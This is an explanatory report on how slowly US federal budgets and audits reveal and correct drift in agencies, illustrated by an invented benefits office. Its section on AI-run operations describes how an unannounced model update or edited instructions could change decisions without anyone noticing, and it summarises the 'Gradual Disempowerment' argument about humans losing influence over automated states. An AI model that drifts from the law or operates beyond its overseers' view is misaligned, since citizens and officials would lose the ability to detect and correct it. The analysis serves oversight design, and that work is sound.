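# Budget and audit delays and the speed of change in AI-run government agencies

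## What do budgets and audits tell outsiders about an agency, and when?

A US federal agency works under laws that Congress writes and under officials whom voters elect or elected officials appoint. Few of these people ever watch the agency at work. They learn about it mostly from its budget, audits of its accounts and programmes, and reports by its inspector general, the independent head of an office inside the agency that audits and investigates it. Congress also has its own audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Except for the budget, which covers future plans, these documents describe past events, sometimes years later.

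Outsiders need budgets and audits because the agency knows more than they do. According to Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, American law has dealt with this since 1887 by making agencies keep records, give reasons and disclose information, so that a judge or legislator can review a decision without matching the agency's expertise. The drawback, he says, is that reviewers increasingly check the procedure instead of the substance.

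An invented case helps show what each document is good for. An office pays a monthly benefit to households below an income limit that Congress wrote into law. When an application lacked a payslip, caseworkers used to write and ask for one. One spring, the office starts refusing these applications instead. Congress did not ask for the change, no department head signed an order for it, and the office does not announce it.

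### What each record shows

Congress sets an agency's budget mainly through appropriations, laws that let the agency spend a stated amount for stated purposes, usually for one fiscal year (the federal one starts on 1 October). The Constitution forbids any withdrawal from the Treasury without an appropriation. *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* (Stiff, 2020) explains that Congress has added statutes to close gaps in this rule. The Purpose Statute requires that the money be spent only on the purposes Congress provided it for. The Antideficiency Act forbids an agency to commit more than it has or to break a condition on the money. The Impoundment Control Act limits the executive branch's power to withhold funds.

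The main readers of the budget are members of Congress and their appropriations committees, and they hold more power than the readers of any other record here. They can cut the sum, refuse it, or attach a rider, which is a condition on how the agency uses the money. The committees also publish reports alongside their bills. These reports do not bind an agency as a statute does, but Aherne (2023) notes in *Appropriations Report Language* that they still affect agencies.

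The benefits office's budget, though, would show very little, because salaries and computers cost about the same whether caseworkers refuse too many people or too few. The benefits may not come out of an annual appropriation. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, a think tank on federal finances, puts appropriations at about a quarter of federal spending, and permanent laws govern many benefit programmes. A drop in total payments would eventually appear in the spending figures, but a better job market would produce the same drop.

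A financial audit has a narrower purpose, which is to check whether the accounts are right. Auditors give an opinion on whether an agency's financial statements present its finances fairly "in all material respects", meaning without errors large enough to mislead a reader. The Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990 requires executive agencies to be audited this way every year, and the inspector general either does the audit or hires a firm to do it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). If an agency's records are too poor to support an opinion, the auditors issue a disclaimer. The Defense Department received its eighth disclaimer in a row in December 2025.

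The government as a whole has the same problem. The Treasury Department must send audited government-wide accounts to the President and Congress within six months of the end of the fiscal year, and GAO has disclaimed an opinion on them for 28 years. GAO's *Financial Audit* (2026) attributes the latest disclaimer mainly to problems with the Defense Department's books, poor accounting for transactions between agencies, and weaknesses in how the government prepares the statements. The President and Congress receive these results every year and can demand repairs, but a disclaimer does not cut off funding, and Congress has kept funding the Defense Department through all eight of its disclaimers.

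Outsiders would learn little about the benefits office even from a clean audit opinion. Auditors can confirm that each payment matches an approved claim and that the totals add up. A household that the office wrongly refused gets no payment, so the ledger has almost no record of it. Financial auditors also report on compliance with the law, but only on provisions that have a material effect on the statements. The government's information about money it did pay out is also incomplete. Agencies estimated $186 billion of improper payments for fiscal 2025, but that total leaves out certain programmes.

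The performance audit, which examines whether a programme works as the law intends, is the record that fits the case. GAO writes the standards for government auditors, and its *Types of GAGAS Engagements* lists the questions such an audit can address, including whether benefits go to people according to the eligibility rules and whether people entitled to a benefit can actually get it. An auditor who compared a sample of refused files with the statute would have a good chance of spotting the payslip rule.

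But someone has to choose to audit this programme and ask this question. GAO's *GAGAS Performance Audits* (2021) gives the example of an efficiency audit that studies how long a state takes to get unemployment benefits to an applicant. Such an audit might make the benefits office look better than before, because an office works faster when it stops writing letters about missing payslips. GAO intends audits for legislators, oversight bodies, the agency's own managers and the public. The auditors can only recommend changes, but managers can change the practice, and Congress can hold a hearing, rewrite the law or put a condition on next year's money.

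Inspectors general do much of this auditing from inside. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 of them under federal statutes in July 2026. They have direct access to the agency's records and can issue subpoenas and hire their own staff, and the head of the agency cannot block an audit except in some national security cases. They can review the same subject in very different ways. One inspector general looked at waiting times for veterans' health care by auditing several medical centres across a region, inspecting access to care at a single centre, and investigating employees at another who had allegedly manipulated the figures to meet a target.

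The head of the agency is the first to read an inspector general's report, and is the only reader who could restore the old payslip practice with a single instruction. Congress also reads the report, and the public can too. The inspector general must keep both the agency head and Congress informed of serious problems, but has no power to run the programme. Inspectors general also have limited independence, because agency heads appoint 35 of the 70 inspectors general and a president can remove most of the others after giving Congress 30 days' notice and written reasons.

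### From event to change

Several steps separate an event in an agency from a change of course, and each takes time. The dates below are invented, on the assumption that auditors visit the benefits office every two years and last visited in February of year 1.

| Step | What happens | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The office starts to refuse applications without a payslip | March, year 1 |
| Record | Auditors examine a sample of refused applications | February, year 3 |
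| Publication | The audit report comes out | December, year 3 |
| Reading | The department head and committee staff go through it | January, year 4 |
| Decision | The department head orders the old practice back | March, year 4 |
| Change | Caseworkers ask for missing payslips again | June, year 4 |

*Latency* is the time between an event in an agency and the moment an outsider can act on a record of it. Here it is 33 months, from the first refusals to the published report. Latency depends on the audit interval and the reporting delay. The *audit interval* is the time between two audits of the same activity, in this case 24 months. The *reporting delay* is the time from the auditors' examination of an activity to the publication of their findings, in this case 10 months. The office changed its practice just after an audit, so almost the whole interval passed before auditors examined the change.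 If the office had made the change just before the second audit, latency would have been little more than the reporting delay.

The *correction delay* is the time from publication until the agency changes. Here it is another six months, which covers reading the report, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. In all, applicants face the wrong test for 39 months. The evidence is in the office's own files throughout, but nobody outside has looked at it, those who have looked have not yet published, or those who have read the report have not yet acted. These causes need different remedies, so it helps to measure the delays separately.

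Reports also reach different outsiders at different times. Inspectors general summarise their work twice a year. According to the Congressional Research Service, the summary goes to the agency head by 30 April or 31 October. The agency head has 30 days to pass it to Congress, with comments but without alterations, and 60 days to make it public. Each summary must list earlier recommendations that the agency has still not carried out, which suggests that findings do not always lead promptly to changes. The measured time that budgets and audits take varies a good deal.

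A caseworker who thinks the payslip rule is wrong may get it examined much sooner by complaining to the inspector general, and the law protects the complainant's identity. A complaint in April of year 1 could bring in investigators that spring, before the next audit. The inspector general may have more pressing work, so an investigation isn't guaranteed. But a complaint can cut out most of the audit interval, which is the largest part of the delay in this example.

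### What counts as drift

*Drift* is a lasting difference between what an agency does and what the law and its accountable officials direct it to do. The payslip rule is an example of drift because applicants who meet the income limit lose a benefit that Congress gave them, month after month, and nobody with authority over the office chose that result.

An error is smaller than drift. If a caseworker misreads a payslip and refuses a family that qualifies, the next family still gets a correct decision, and an appeal can correct the first. But an error that keeps repeating can become drift. If a software fault makes the office refuse every application with a blank field, that is an error at first, but after a year it is also drift, even if nobody intended it.

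Fraud requires someone to intentionally deceive the programme for gain, as when an applicant invents a low income or an employee approves claims for a cousin. An office can drift from the law even when everyone in it is honest, and a clerk can steal from an office that otherwise follows the law. Fraud and drift may overlap if an office falsifies its records to hide how far it has moved.

A lawful change of policy is the hardest case to distinguish from drift. Suppose the department head had the legal power to require a payslip with every application, and used it openly after an election fought on that issue. The office would then refuse the same households on the same day. Some people would think the policy harsh, but it would not be drift, because people who answer to voters ordered it within the law. If the statute forbids the order, an office that obeys it has departed from the law, whoever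 signed it. Refusal figures alone therefore cannot show whether an office has drifted. An auditor also has to find out who authorised the change and whether they had the right to.

### When AI systems do the work

An *AI-run operation* is agency work in which AI systems make most routine decisions and take most routine actions, while people set goals and handle exceptions, which are records that fail an automated test and go to a person for review. No federal agency is AI-run today, but agencies have a large and growing number of separate uses for AI. Caputo cites the government's 2025 inventory, which lists 3,611 uses, 445 of them in the "high-impact" category. He also points out that the government is cutting its expert staff at the same time.

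Such an operation would change through *reconfiguration*, a change to the models, instructions, permissions, workflows or staffing that determine how it behaves. Most reconfiguration is ordinary maintenance, but the payslip rule could be introduced the same way. In an office of people, a supervisor has to tell the caseworkers about a new rule, so they know it exists. In an AI-run office, someone could edit a line of instructions, or a supplier could deliver a new version of a model that happens to treat incomplete files more severely, in which case perhaps nobody would know. Caputo proposes a legal test for when an update amounts to amending the rule that a system applies, which would require the agency to go through a formal process first. Oversight that only approves a system once would miss later updates, and the six German officials interviewed for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI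 in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) described something close to that.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose their influence over governments without any sudden takeover by machines. States serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, and partly because states need them as taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Officials also apply the law with some judgement and occasionally refuse an order. If AI systems replace these people, elections may go on as before while the state needs its citizens less and has less reason to serve them. The paper compares the result to countries that live on oil revenue, where governments depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less.

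Governments would still have reasons to replace employees with AI systems. The systems work without rest, and if their owners can control them, they take no bribes and do not challenge authority out of personal conviction. The lack of such challenges should worry outsiders, since employees who object are often the ones who report problems. Kulveit and colleagues add that people can question an official, but an AI system's decision process may be too complex for humans to review, or reviewable only with the help of more AI.

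This argument is about mechanisms, and its conclusion extends as far as human extinction, well beyond what happens in a benefits office. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Human staff are not reliable guardians either; in the invented case, it was people who tightened the test. Kulveit and colleagues grant that an automated state might have less petty corruption and better services. Caputo expects AI to help Congress, courts and the public too, by letting them search large records at far lower cost.

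A narrower claim survives these objections, however far AI progresses. News gets out of an agency quickly through its employees. If three hundred caseworkers apply the payslip rule, they all know of it within days, and any one of them can complain. If ten supervisors oversee AI systems that do the same work, fewer people can notice the rule, and they will do so only if they look at the refused files. Outsiders would then depend more on audits, with their delays. Some refused applicants would still protest, but each sees only one refusal, and it is hard to tell from that whether the rule has changed or a clerk has made a mistake.

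## How old is a budget decision when the money is spent?

Outsiders who use a budget to learn what an agency is about to do are relying on an old plan. By the time the agency can spend the money, the plan is at least a year and a half old, and often older because Congress finishes late. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026. Two months later, Congress had enacted none of that year's twelve regular appropriations bills, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*.

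### The steps in one budget

Work on a budget starts inside the executive branch, long before Congress sees any figures. In spring, about 18 months before the fiscal year begins, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget, usually sends agencies its planning guidance (Congressional Research Service, *The Executive Budget Process Timeline*, 2025). In most agencies, lower-level units then draft their requests, and each level of management reviews them in turn. The units usually start with the cost of continuing existing programmes and add new ones if there is money left (Congressional Research Service, *The Role of Executive Agencies in Budget Development*, 2024).

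The agency sends its request to OMB in September, about 13 months before the fiscal year starts. OMB's examiners review it, and around the end of November OMB tells the agency how much it may ask for and sometimes which policies to change. The agency can appeal this decision, which officials call passback. The president must then send Congress one budget for the whole government by the first Monday of February. This budget is a proposal, so agencies defend it at hearings and in written justifications. Congress is supposed to pass the twelve appropriations bills by 1 October.

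Once an appropriation is law, OMB releases the money in portions, and the agency commits it by hiring people or signing contracts. A standard appropriation lapses if the agency has not committed the money by 30 September. The agency then certifies its accounts by mid-November, and auditors examine them. The U.S. Department of Education, describing its own budget process, says all of this takes two and a half years or more for a single fiscal year. It says planning starts about 15 months before the fiscal year, so the ages below may be a few months too high for some agencies.

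Because the process takes this long, an agency is always working on several budgets at once. In the summer of 2026, a typical agency was spending its fiscal 2026 money, defending its fiscal 2027 request in Congress and preparing its fiscal 2028 request for OMB. It had to plan for 2028 without knowing what Congress would give it for 2027. An outsider who wants to know what the agency is doing now has to check which year a budget document covers, because the newest one describes a year that has not begun.

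### The fiscal 2027 calendar

The table shows the age of the fiscal 2027 plan, measured from the start of April 2025, 18 months before the fiscal year starts. The deadlines for agencies and the president come from OMB's *Section 25—Summary of Requirements* (2025), part of its annual budget instructions.

| Date | Step | Age of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Planning starts | 0 months |
| 8 September 2025 | Agencies' requests are due at OMB | 5 months |
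| End of November 2025 | OMB's usual time for passback | 8 months |
| 2 February 2026 | The president's budget is due | 10 months |
| 3 April 2026 | The White House releases the budget | 12 months |
| 2 September 2026 | The president signs a stopgap law | 17 months |
| 1 October 2026 | The fiscal year starts | 18 months |
| 11 December 2026 | The stopgap expires | 20 months |
| 31 March 2027 | A further stopgap would expire, if Congress accepts the White House's date | 24 months |
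| 30 September 2027 | The fiscal year ends | 30 months |
| End of March 2028 | Audited government-wide accounts are due | 36 months |

Some direction from the top came late even within the executive branch. A list of OMB memoranda dates the office's research priorities for fiscal 2027 to 23 September 2025, 15 days after the agencies' deadline. The budget itself came out on 3 April 2026, as Nagabhushan, Hettinger and colleagues (2026) noted in *President Trump Unveils FY 2027 Budget Request*. That was 60 days after the February deadline, which no president has met since 2015, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget.

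In March 2026, sources told the Washington Examiner that the president was holding back his fiscal 2027 budget proposal because of the war in Iran and the unsettled fiscal 2026 funding of the Department of Homeland Security (*Trump won't submit his budget request without Iran and DHS 'stability'*, 2026). If so, the delay in one year's budget helped delay the next.

Congress then passed a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds agencies, mostly at last year's level, until full appropriations pass. The Senate approved it 90 to 6 on 8 August and the House 370 to 48 on 1 September, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The president signed it on 2 September 2026 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026).

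This gave Congress ten more weeks of the new fiscal year to finish the twelve regular bills, but by late November the House had passed only three and the Senate none. The chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee published drafts of all twelve between 10 and 16 November. The law firm Akin, in *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), expected the drafts to serve only as a starting point for negotiations.

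In Thanksgiving week, the White House asked for exceptions to a further continuing resolution that would run to 31 March 2027. They included $2 billion more for NASA's Artemis programme, $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence project and over $20 billion for submarines, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). In Congress, Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the appropriations committee, expected an extension to February or March, according to Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026). Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House committee, preferred February, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*.

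Congress had not reached a deal by 3 December, when The Rio Times published *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January. If Congress agrees to the White House's date, the final decision on fiscal 2027 may come halfway through that fiscal year, when the plan is two years old. A Congress elected after the president proposed the plan would make the decision.

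The ages in the table are too high in one respect and too low in another. They are too high for the parts of the plan that officials revised along the way. For example, a figure that OMB changed at passback in late November 2025 was only ten months old when the fiscal year began, and the White House's list of exceptions was new when Congress received it.

Agencies started fiscal 2027 under a continuing resolution that kept them on the terms of fiscal 2026, for which planning began in spring 2024. The fiscal 2026 plan was 30 months old on 1 October 2026 and would be three years old by the end of March 2027. Congress had settled the fiscal 2026 money for many departments in February 2026, eight months before fiscal 2027 began.

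### How fiscal 2026 compares

Fiscal 2026 started worse, with a 43-day shutdown (Townhall, *It's Official*, 2026). Congress eventually passed eleven of the twelve regular spending bills, combined into three laws. The president signed the last of these on 3 February 2026 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 7148 Signed into Law*, 2026). It covered defence, health, education, transport and other areas, but Congress could not agree on Homeland Security (NCC Washington Report, *President Trump signs bill funding all federal departments through 2026 except DHS*, 2026). By 3 February, the fiscal year was four months old and the plan was 22 months old.

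Parts of the Department of Homeland Security had no funding from 14 February to 30 April, which The Rio Times calls the longest lapse on record for a federal department. The president signed the department's appropriation on 30 April, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 7147 Signed into Law* (2026). The department then had five months left to carry out a one-year budget based on a plan that was 25 months old.

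### What a continuing resolution freezes

The current resolution (Congressional Record, 2026) keeps spending in each area of government at the rate set by the fiscal 2026 laws. Agencies must also follow the conditions in those laws, so last year's riders still apply. They may not start or resume any project or activity for which they had no money or authority in fiscal 2026, and they must take "only the most limited funding action" that keeps existing work going. Legally guaranteed benefit payments continue at the level current law requires.

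The Defense Department faces tighter limits. It may not produce an item that had no production money before, or raise production above last year's rate. Its ban on new starts covers individual budget lines and parts of programmes, whereas the ban for other agencies refers only to a "project or activity". The House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary*, which describes an earlier House version, treats restrictions like these as standard in continuing resolutions.

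Congress can write exceptions into a continuing resolution, such as the one that lets the Census Bureau spend fast enough to keep building and testing its systems for the 2030 census, but agencies without an exception have to wait. A continuing resolution lengthens the gap between planning and funding, which the Congressional Research Service warns might make it harder for agencies to plan new programmes or respond to changing circumstances.

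A continuing resolution's freeze on new activities does not restrict how an agency does work that it already has money for. The hypothetical benefits office that started refusing applications without a payslip already had money to process applications, and the new rule cost nothing, so a continuing resolution would not have delayed it. The same would be true of most reconfiguration in an AI-run office, including letting the software handle cases that used to go to a caseworker. Other laws might require approval for some of these changes.

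The continuing resolution could delay a purchase. An agency can draw its salary money faster than usual to avoid sending employees home without pay, but only after it has cut or put off other administrative costs. Those costs would probably include new software, so an agency short of money might have to keep its staff and delay the system meant to replace them. However, the resolution also extends the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps agencies pay for new computer systems, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

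### Would a budget reveal automation?

Outsiders could notice that an agency had handed most of its work to AI if the change altered its spending on software or on salaries, which are a large expense. Consider two invented scenarios for the benefits office, which has one account for its running costs, separate from the benefits it pays. In the first, the office cuts staff and buys software. In the second, it keeps everyone, moves the caseworkers to answering telephones, and lets software it already rents take over the decisions at no extra charge, so its spending stays the same.

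| | Before | Staff cut | Staff moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| Salaries | $30 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| Software and contracts | $5 million | $25 million | $5 million |
| Rent and other costs | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Account total | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Applications that software decides | 10% | 90% | 90% |

The account total stays at $40 million while software goes from deciding one application in ten to deciding nine in ten. A member of Congress who looked only at that total would see no change in the office. A continuing resolution could carry the same $40 million forward while the office made such a change, as long as the office could pay for the software under its existing authority.

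The staff cuts would show up elsewhere in the budget. Under OMB's instructions, agencies must report each account's spending by type and summarize its employment. Readers of those schedules could see pay fall by $20 million, purchases rise by the same amount, and 200 jobs disappear. An agency that wants money for information technology must also describe its technology portfolio. OMB's *Section 51—Basic Justification Materials* (2025) tells agencies to justify significant changes in employment in their budget requests.

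A flat budget therefore does not hide automation completely, but not all of this information reaches Congress. The justification goes to OMB first, and the president can change an agency's request before lawmakers see it, so the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress ask agencies what OMB removed or altered. The instructions also require agencies to report any redesign of their work that comes from technology investments and saves money. The benefits office could argue that this instruction did not apply, because it spent all of its former salary money on software and saved nothing.

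The figures are also late. Suppose the office cuts its staff in October 2026, at the start of fiscal 2027. If it planned the cuts, estimates might appear in the budget due in February 2027. Otherwise, the agency would certify the actual figures in November 2027, and they would appear in the budget due in February 2028, 16 months after the change. The government has more current figures. The Office of Personnel Management's *Agency Planning Budget Performance and Workforce Alignment Framework* schedules a review of agencies' staffing plans every quarter. Congress could learn of the cuts within months if it asked for the results.

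When the office moves its staff instead, the dollar figures in the table and the number of employees stay the same. Only a count of who or what decides the applications would reveal the change, and the standard spending and employment schedules do not include one. An agency might volunteer that count in a written justification, or a committee might demand it. Otherwise, a reader would need an audit, a complaint or an employee willing to talk.

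Even the staff cuts would show only that the office had automated. As with the payslip rule, the running costs would look the same whether or not the decisions followed the law.

### Should the cycle be faster?

The most thorough recent review of this question covered the Pentagon's planning, programming, budgeting and execution process, which dates from the 1960s. In its final report, *Defense Resourcing for the Future* (2024), a commission created by Congress found the process too slow to keep up with new technology and changing threats, and proposed a new system to replace it.

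Several of its recommendations would loosen the rules described above. The department could move larger sums between programmes without asking Congress first, start some new programmes during a continuing resolution, and carry a small share of its operating money into the following year. It would also have fewer, broader budget lines to manage. The current delay is a problem for anyone buying technology, because a programme office that asks for a particular AI system in the spring may find, when the money arrives 18 months later, that the supplier has replaced that system more than once.

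The commission was mainly concerned with an agency that knows what it wants but cannot get the money in time. Some of its remedies could make it harder for outsiders to notice a change in an agency. For example, if the benefits office's account were merged into a larger one, its staff cuts would be harder to find in the spending schedules. The commission also recommended better systems for sharing budget information between the Pentagon and Congress, which could make up for this if lawmakers received detailed figures often enough.

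There are also good reasons for a budget to take time. A request passes through several levels of managers, then OMB's examiners, then committees in two chambers, and any of them can object that a plan is wasteful or unlawful before the agency spends anything on it. Committees can also follow up on the directives in their non-binding reports. The U.S. Department of Education tries to carry out these directives to stay on good terms with the committees, and it has to explain in its next budget justification what it did about each one. A committee that asked how many decisions software makes would wait about a year for the answer, but it could ask again every year.

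Annual funding also forces agencies to return to Congress every year. An office with a permanent sum to spend as it saw fit could respond to new technology at once, but Congress would lose a regular occasion to set conditions. The freeze during a continuing resolution also protects Congress's power to set them. The current law bars certain grants that would "impinge on final funding prerogatives", meaning that they would commit money before Congress has made its decision. Without such limits, an agency could launch a large automated programme in October and argue in March that it was too expensive to cancel. Congress can also act faster than the annual cycle by attaching a rider to a continuing resolution.

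Stability is a weaker argument for the present system. Contractors, grant recipients and employees benefit from knowing a year ahead what the government will pay for, and a slow budget could tell them if it arrived on time. Repeated stopgaps make funding less predictable. The commentary on Mondaq warned that carrying unfinished bills into 2027 would prolong uncertainty for all three groups. Much of the delay in fiscal 2026 and 2027 came from disputes over immigration, the war and the elections, which a shorter planning phase would not have settled.

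The case for a slow budget cycle is strongest for decisions about what the government should do and how much it should spend. It is much weaker for decisions about how an office does its work, because the budget process barely controls those, however fast it runs. If planning began six months before the fiscal year instead of 18, the benefits office would get newer software, but Congress still would not find out that the software had started deciding nine in ten applications. To learn that, Congress would need to ask for a count of automated decisions, which it could do without changing the budget calendar.

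## How long does an audit take to change an agency?

If Congress asked auditors how many of an office's decisions are made by software, it would probably wait more than a year for a published answer. Any change the auditors recommended could take several more years. Some of this time is spent getting the facts right, and the rest is spent waiting for auditors to become available or for an agency to act on findings it already has.

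### From selection to publication

Nearly all performance audits at GAO begin when Congress asks for them, either in a letter from a committee or in a law. According to GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan*, work that Congress requested or mandated took up 96% of GAO's resources for audits and similar work in fiscal 2025. GAO's head, the Comptroller General, chose the subjects of the other 4%. Congress made 538 requests that year, according to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. GAO's senior managers decide the order and timing of the work after consulting the committees.

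Inspectors general have more choice about what to audit. They generally publish an annual work plan that combines audits required by law with audits of the programmes they consider riskiest, such as those that spend a lot of money or did badly in the past. A small benefits office with a clean record could remain a low priority for years.

Once auditors have a subject, they narrow it to a few questions they can answer (scoping), collect evidence (fieldwork), write a draft, and send it to the agency for comment. The table applies these stages to the invented benefits office. Its auditors examined refused applications in February of year 3 and published their report that December.

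| Stage | Dates | What happens | Error that the stage prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | October, year 2 | The inspector general puts the office on the work plan | Spending scarce staff on a programme with fewer problems |
| Scoping | November, year 2 to January, year 3 | Auditors learn the eligibility rules and decide to test refusals | Testing the wrong thing, such as speed instead of accuracy |
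| Fieldwork | February to June, year 3 | Auditors compare refused files with the statute and interview caseworkers | Missing a pattern, or seeing one in a few odd cases |
| Draft | July to September, year 3 | A colleague from outside the team checks each statement against the evidence | Publishing a claim that the evidence does not support |
| Comments | October and November, year 3 | The office reads the draft and replies | Misreading the rules, or leaving out a good explanation |
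| Publication | December, year 3 | The report comes out with its recommendations | |

GAO's standards for government auditors account for much of this schedule because they require auditors to plan the work, gather enough suitable evidence, supervise the people who gather it, and get the views of the officials responsible for the programme.

The extra months spent meeting the evidence standard can make an audit less likely to miss a problem. Suppose one refusal in twenty is based on the payslip rule. An auditor who pulls ten refused files at random has about a 60% chance of finding no such case, and could report that the office is following the law. With a hundred files, the chance of missing the rule falls below 1%. But a hundred files take longer to read, and the auditors also have to find out whether those households met the income limit, which is hard without the payslips.

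Agencies usually get up to 30 days to comment on a GAO draft. GAO's first report under a provision of the fiscal 2023 defence act found that the Defense Department took 34 days on average, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The department took 71 days to comment on one report and missed so many deadlines on another that GAO published without its comments. It must also check some drafts for secret or sensitive material, which took about a month on average. Even so, 34 days is less than a tenth of a year-long audit, so abolishing comments would save little time and remove a protection against mistakes.

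### Measured durations

The inspector general of BART, the San Francisco area's rail system, follows GAGAS, the same standards that federal auditors use. Performance audits can take 12 to 18 months under the version updated in 2024, according to the office's *Understanding GAGAS Performance Audit Duration*.

Canada's Auditor General similarly told Parliament that a performance audit usually takes 18 months from the official decision to do it until the report reaches Parliament, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. Auditors need the time to learn how the programme works, talk to everyone they need to, and go through several drafts with the department to catch factual errors. They can work faster on a single item in an area that isn't too complex. For example, they might finish sooner if they checked only whether the benefits office refuses applications without payslips.

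GAO scored 98% for timeliness in fiscal 2025, but that score measures whether Congress got GAO's work on time, not how many months the work took.

None of these durations includes the time a programme waits before auditors choose it, and audit queues can be long. In fiscal 2016 the Defense Contract Audit Agency, which checks what defence contractors charge the government, took an average of 885 days to complete an audit of a contractor's costs, counted from the day it accepted the contractor's submission as adequate. Only 138 of those days (16%) were audit work, according to Crowell & Moring's *GAO Report Reveals That DCAA’s Audit Backlog Continues* (2017), a law firm's summary of GAO's findings. GAO found that a shortage of available staff was the main cause of late starts.

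The audits probably took longer than 138 days on average. Crowell & Moring points out that the 138-day average includes submissions that the agency judged low-risk and closed without an audit, in about 72 days. Nearly two-thirds of the backlog that the agency had cleared since 2012 appears to have been closed without an audit.

Congress then set a one-year deadline for such audits in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2018, and the agency later reported that it had cleared the backlog by the end of that fiscal year. These were audits of contractors' bills, which differ from performance audits, but any audit office can likewise shorten its queue by hiring more auditors or examining fewer files.

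### After the report

An agency must issue a formal decision on each finding in an inspector general's audit, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026), but it can disagree with a finding, or agree and then do nothing for years.

Each year, GAO checks what share of its past recommendations agencies have carried out. Through fiscal 2024, it checked recommendations made four years earlier, and the rate was 77% in fiscal 2022, 75% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. For fiscal 2025, GAO switched to recommendations made five years earlier, and the rate was 77%. Agencies had an extra year to act, so the increase does not show that they got faster.

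The share of recommendations carried out after five years gives a rough estimate of the correction delay. If agencies worked at a steady pace and reached 77% after five years, they would have carried out half of all recommendations after about three years and three months. The true midpoint may well be earlier, because agencies can deal with the easy recommendations first and may never carry out some of the others. A recommendation to reverse the payslip rule would be one of the easy ones, since the department head could do so with a single instruction.

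The rate also varies between agencies. At the Defense Department it was 67%, according to Legis1, a site that covers Congress. In November 2025, Energy had 163 open GAO recommendations, Homeland Security had 160, and Health and Human Services had 149, according to Beecher Local's *War Department, VA have highest number of unresolved audit recommendations* (2025). (The War Department is the administration's name for the Defense Department.) Veterans Affairs had 207 at the end of September 2025, and Defense had more than 1,300 in May 2025. Some departments still had open recommendations from the early 2000s.

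Since 2015 GAO has also written to the heads of selected agencies about its priority recommendations, the ones it considers most important. These letters do not always speed things up. In May 2025 GAO listed 39 priority recommendations for the Department of Homeland Security. By July 2026 the department had carried out five, and GAO had dropped two that no longer applied and added seven, so the total was again 39 (HSToday's *GAO: DHS Faces 39 Priority Recommendations*). NASA made no progress on four of its priority recommendations in a year, according to Legis1. Priority recommendations are probably harder than average, so these two cases may make agencies look slower than they usually are.

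GAO has also raised more than 1,150 matters for Congress to consider since 2000. Nearly 80% of them have closed, but 277 were still open on 9 April 2026, according to GAO (2026). Of those, 123 had been open for five years or less, according to MeriTalk, so the other 154 had been open longer. Bills before the last two Congresses would have at least partly addressed 103 of the 277.

Some corrections come too late to help with the event that prompted them. GAO has made 484 recommendations about the COVID-19 pandemic since 2020. Congress and agencies had carried out just over half of them by March 2025, and GAO now presents the rest as preparation for future emergencies.

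### The High-Risk List

Since 1990, GAO has kept a High-Risk List of government operations that are especially vulnerable to fraud, waste or mismanagement, or that need an overhaul. It updates the list every two years, at the start of each new Congress. In June 2026 the list had 38 areas, and half of them had been on it since 2007 or earlier. Five dated from 1990, including Medicare, NASA's purchasing and the enforcement of tax laws. In 1995 GAO added the Defense Department's financial management, the source of the department's repeated audit disclaimers.

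| Year GAO listed the area | Areas still listed in June 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1999 | 9 | Medicare; Defense Department financial management |
| 2000–2009 | 15 | Federal disability programmes; food safety |
| 2010–2019 | 8 | Veterans' health care; purchases of information technology |
| 2020–2025 | 6 | Unemployment insurance; disaster assistance |

The table makes long stays on the list look more typical than they are, because it leaves out the 29 areas that GAO has removed since 1990 for making enough progress. Many of the areas are also very broad, so an agency can fix many separate faults while its area stays on the list. "Ensuring the Cybersecurity of the Nation", for example, has been on the list since 1997 and has no obvious finishing point.

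Still, the officials responsible for these programmes have known about the problems for years, sometimes decades, so they would learn little from another audit. They may lack money, staff or authority, or have other priorities, and faster reporting would not change that.

### Are the watchdogs getting slower?

The deadlines allow about four months for an inspector general's twice-yearly summary to become public. For the half-year that ends on 30 September, the agency head must receive the summary by 31 October. The agency head then has 30 days to send it to Congress and 60 more to make it public, so the final deadline is 29 January. For the half-year that ends on 31 March, it is 29 July.

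An audit that an inspector general finishes on 1 April could therefore first appear in a public summary almost ten months later, even if everyone meets their deadlines. Inspectors general usually publish the audits themselves sooner, so a late summary mostly keeps outsiders from seeing which older recommendations the agency has ignored.

The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that promotes effective government, combined these summaries from the Cabinet departments with federal staffing data in an analysis updated on 12 August 2026. The summaries for the second half of fiscal 2025 came out 106 days after the period ended, compared with an average of 53 days from 2020 to 2024.

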